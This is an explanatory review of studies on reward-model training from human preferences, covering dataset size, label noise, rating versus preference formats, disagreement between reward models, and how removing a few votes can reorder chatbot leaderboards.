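In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) compared four public datasets by training reward models with 350 million to seven billion parameters on samples of different sizes. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset generally rose with sample size, but slowly. Average gains were largest on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling of the sample. The seven-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones.

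They also used RewardBench, a standard test of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. For most datasets and most kinds of question, more data did not improve the score, and it sometimes lowered it. The data's relevance to the test mattered more than its size. For example, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF led to better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

Shen and colleagues then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs. In 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and model, the reward model kept more than 88% of its best accuracy. These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because random guessing is right 50% of the time and so would keep 71% of a best accuracy of 70%. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but most stayed on the same side of it.

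Accuracy is a poor guide to variance here. If 90% of annotators prefer A, flipping 30% of the labels at random reduces this to 66%, which still favours A, so with a large dataset the accuracy might barely change. But for closely matched answers, the fitted reward gap shrinks to about 40% of its true size while its standard deviation stays the same. Correcting for the shrinkage multiplies the variance by 6.25, so a researcher would need about six times as many preferences for the same precision.

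Flipped labels even improved one measure for a model trained on UltraFeedback, reducing the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes from 0.183 to 0.086. The model trained on the original labels was presumably overconfident, and the noise moved its predictions closer to 50%.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing scores and preferences directly. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people usually judged each pair. The researchers trained reward models with 70 billion parameters on these data and tested them on RewardBench.

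| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Plain preferences | 91.5 |
| Preferences with a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then plain preferences | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The weighted method multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, according to how much better annotators found the winner. It came within 0.3 points of training on the helpfulness ratings, and Wang and colleagues conclude that format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The two formats also complemented each other, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

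Most of these differences are small. With 2,985 test pairs, a score near 92% has a standard error of roughly half a point, not counting variation between training runs. The 1.5-point advantage of helpfulness ratings over plain preferences is more likely to be real, although plain preferences scored higher on the reasoning questions (97.9 against 95.8).

The data are also unusually clean. For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar judgements and dropped the pair if these differed too much or averaged to a tie. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The training set has only 6,766 pairs. The comparison measures accuracy at a single dataset size, so it doesn't show how the variance of either format changes with more queries.

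### Millions of pairs

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested whether accuracy keeps improving at a much larger scale. They collected about 15 million preferences from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, by treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on other datasets. The results depended on the kind of test:

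- When the rejected answer was subtly wrong or off-topic, the loss kept falling for all three models.
- When the questions had a correct answer, as in mathematics and coding, the 72-billion model improved throughout. The 7-billion model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest didn't improve on any.
- When the test measured people's or an AI judge's general preferences, the loss soon levelled off or rose, whatever the size of the model.

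Writing style explains part of the third result. Early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer but only 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. More data raised the second figure without lowering the first, so the model relied less on length. But visitors to Chatbot Arena and AI judges often favour longer answers, so the loss on their preferences could rise even as the model learned the forum voters' preferences more precisely. This difference in preferences creates an error floor that more forum votes can't remove.

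When the reward model chose the best of 256 answers, the benefit of more preference pairs also depended on the evaluation. On Alpaca Eval, whose AI judge tends to favour long answers, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after training on 600,000 pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is instructed to value conciseness, results improved up to about 10 million pairs.

Forum data can also reduce the number of purpose-made labels a developer needs. When the researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 7,000 preferences, training it on the forum data first raised its score on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 88.0% to 96.4%. With 800,000 preferences, training on the forum data first raised the score only from 95.9% to 96.8%.

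In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and found that quality determined whether more data helped. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a model with eight billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

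The checking had two stages. In the first, people verified a small set of labels, and language models labelled similar pairs using the verified ones as examples. In the second, an automatic filter kept pairs whose labels agreed with a reward model trained on the human-verified data and with either AI judges or the best current reward model. Reversing the labels of rejected pairs and adding them back improved the results further, which suggests many of those labels were wrong.

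Liu and colleagues give a rare indication of how much results vary between datasets. Before testing different instructions for annotators, they trained reward models on three separate but similar sets of pairs, and the models' average benchmark scores differed by up to 0.6 points. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers then improved the starting model by 0.4 points, which is within that range. Labels from annotators who could also use search engines and other tools improved it by 3.2 points.

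However, filtering by agreement may make a reward model overconfident. If 73% of annotators prefer a certain kind of answer and the filter removes most of the other 27%, the remaining labels are almost unanimous and the fitted reward gap becomes much too large. Measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because the gap still has the right sign.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used one large reward model as the only source of preferences, so there was no question of whose preferences the labels represented. It trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The gains in true reward fitted a curve based on the square root of a logarithm, which keeps rising but more and more slowly. The fit was good across three model sizes and different noise levels. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the largest dataset covered only 1,000 prompts. Here too, the outcome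 was the average gain, not the variance.

### Same preferences, different reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models differ when trained on the same preferences. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times on the same data to get 25 reward models. They did this for three model sizes, up to three billion parameters, and three tasks. Two of the tasks used human preferences, one about summaries and one about a chatbot's answers.

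The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each selected the best of 16 answers, they selected different ones more than half the time on both preference tasks. Using larger models didn't eliminate the disagreement.

These two results are compatible because choosing the best of many answers is much more sensitive to small errors than judging a random pair. Suppose two reward models' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8. The models will rank about 80% of random pairs the same way, but they will give the same answer out of 16 the top score only about half the time. The top answers are often close in quality, so some of this disagreement is harmless.

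More preferences don't remove all of the variance between reward models, because training a policy moves its answers away from the data. In the summarisation task, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models' scores for the policy's answers diverged as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting was weak. The preferences had determined the rewards of familiar answers fairly well, but the rewards of unfamiliar ones still varied with the pretraining seed.

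Averaging several reward models helped, particularly when they were pretrained with different seeds, but it couldn't correct errors they all shared, such as rewarding a long answer that didn't address the question.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured disagreement more directly. They trained ten reward models on the same dataset of about 50,000 preferences and calculated the variance of the ten scores for each answer. The median variance was above 3 on all four parts of RewardBench. The reward gaps between preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially, so constant offsets between the models can't fully explain the disagreement.

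However, the ten models shared every layer except the output layer. The researchers partly trained one network with a single output layer, then added nine more. They froze the rest of the network and trained all ten output layers together on the same data. With fixed features, the preference loss normally has a single minimum, so all ten layers should predict the same reward gaps if they train for long enough. The variance therefore mostly reflects the random starting weights and how soon training stopped, and more training steps could reduce it without new preferences.

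Banerjee and colleagues also measured run-to-run spread, with far more runs than most studies. They trained 80 policies in the usual way and 80 with a stronger drift penalty wherever the reward models disagreed. The true rewards of the second group varied less. Part of the reason may be that a variance above 1 strengthens the penalty in their method, which kept these policies closer to their common starting point and so closer to each other.

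### Removing two votes out of 57,477

Removing a few votes can change even a ranking of chatbots, which seems a much easier case because each chatbot takes part in many comparisons. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

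The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the Bradley-Terry model to confirm that the order has changed. The table shows how many removals were enough to change the top model on several leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes removed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
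| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

These figures do not measure estimator variance, because the method searches for the most damaging votes to remove. A fresh sample of votes would almost never differ in exactly that way, and removing two votes at random would hardly ever change the leader.

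The two ideas are related through the Fisher information. Suppose two leading models each have 5,000 votes with an average information of 0.2 per vote, for a total of 1,000 per model. Removing one surprising loss raises a model's estimated reward by about 1/1,000, so removing two can overturn a lead of 0.002. But the standard deviation of the estimated gap is about 0.045, so models that close are effectively tied, and we shouldn't expect their order to be stable.

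A lead of 0.09 would be twice the standard deviation, and removing about 90 well-chosen votes, or 0.9% of the two models' votes, would overturn it. With 100 times as many votes, the standard deviation would fall to 0.0045, but overturning the same lead would still take about 0.9% of the votes. This share depends mainly on the size of the lead, so it can stay small even when the ranking is very precise.

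This suggests another reason why MT-bench was more stable, despite having far fewer votes. Huang and colleagues point to its expert annotators and carefully designed questions, but it also compared only six models, and the leader may have been further ahead.
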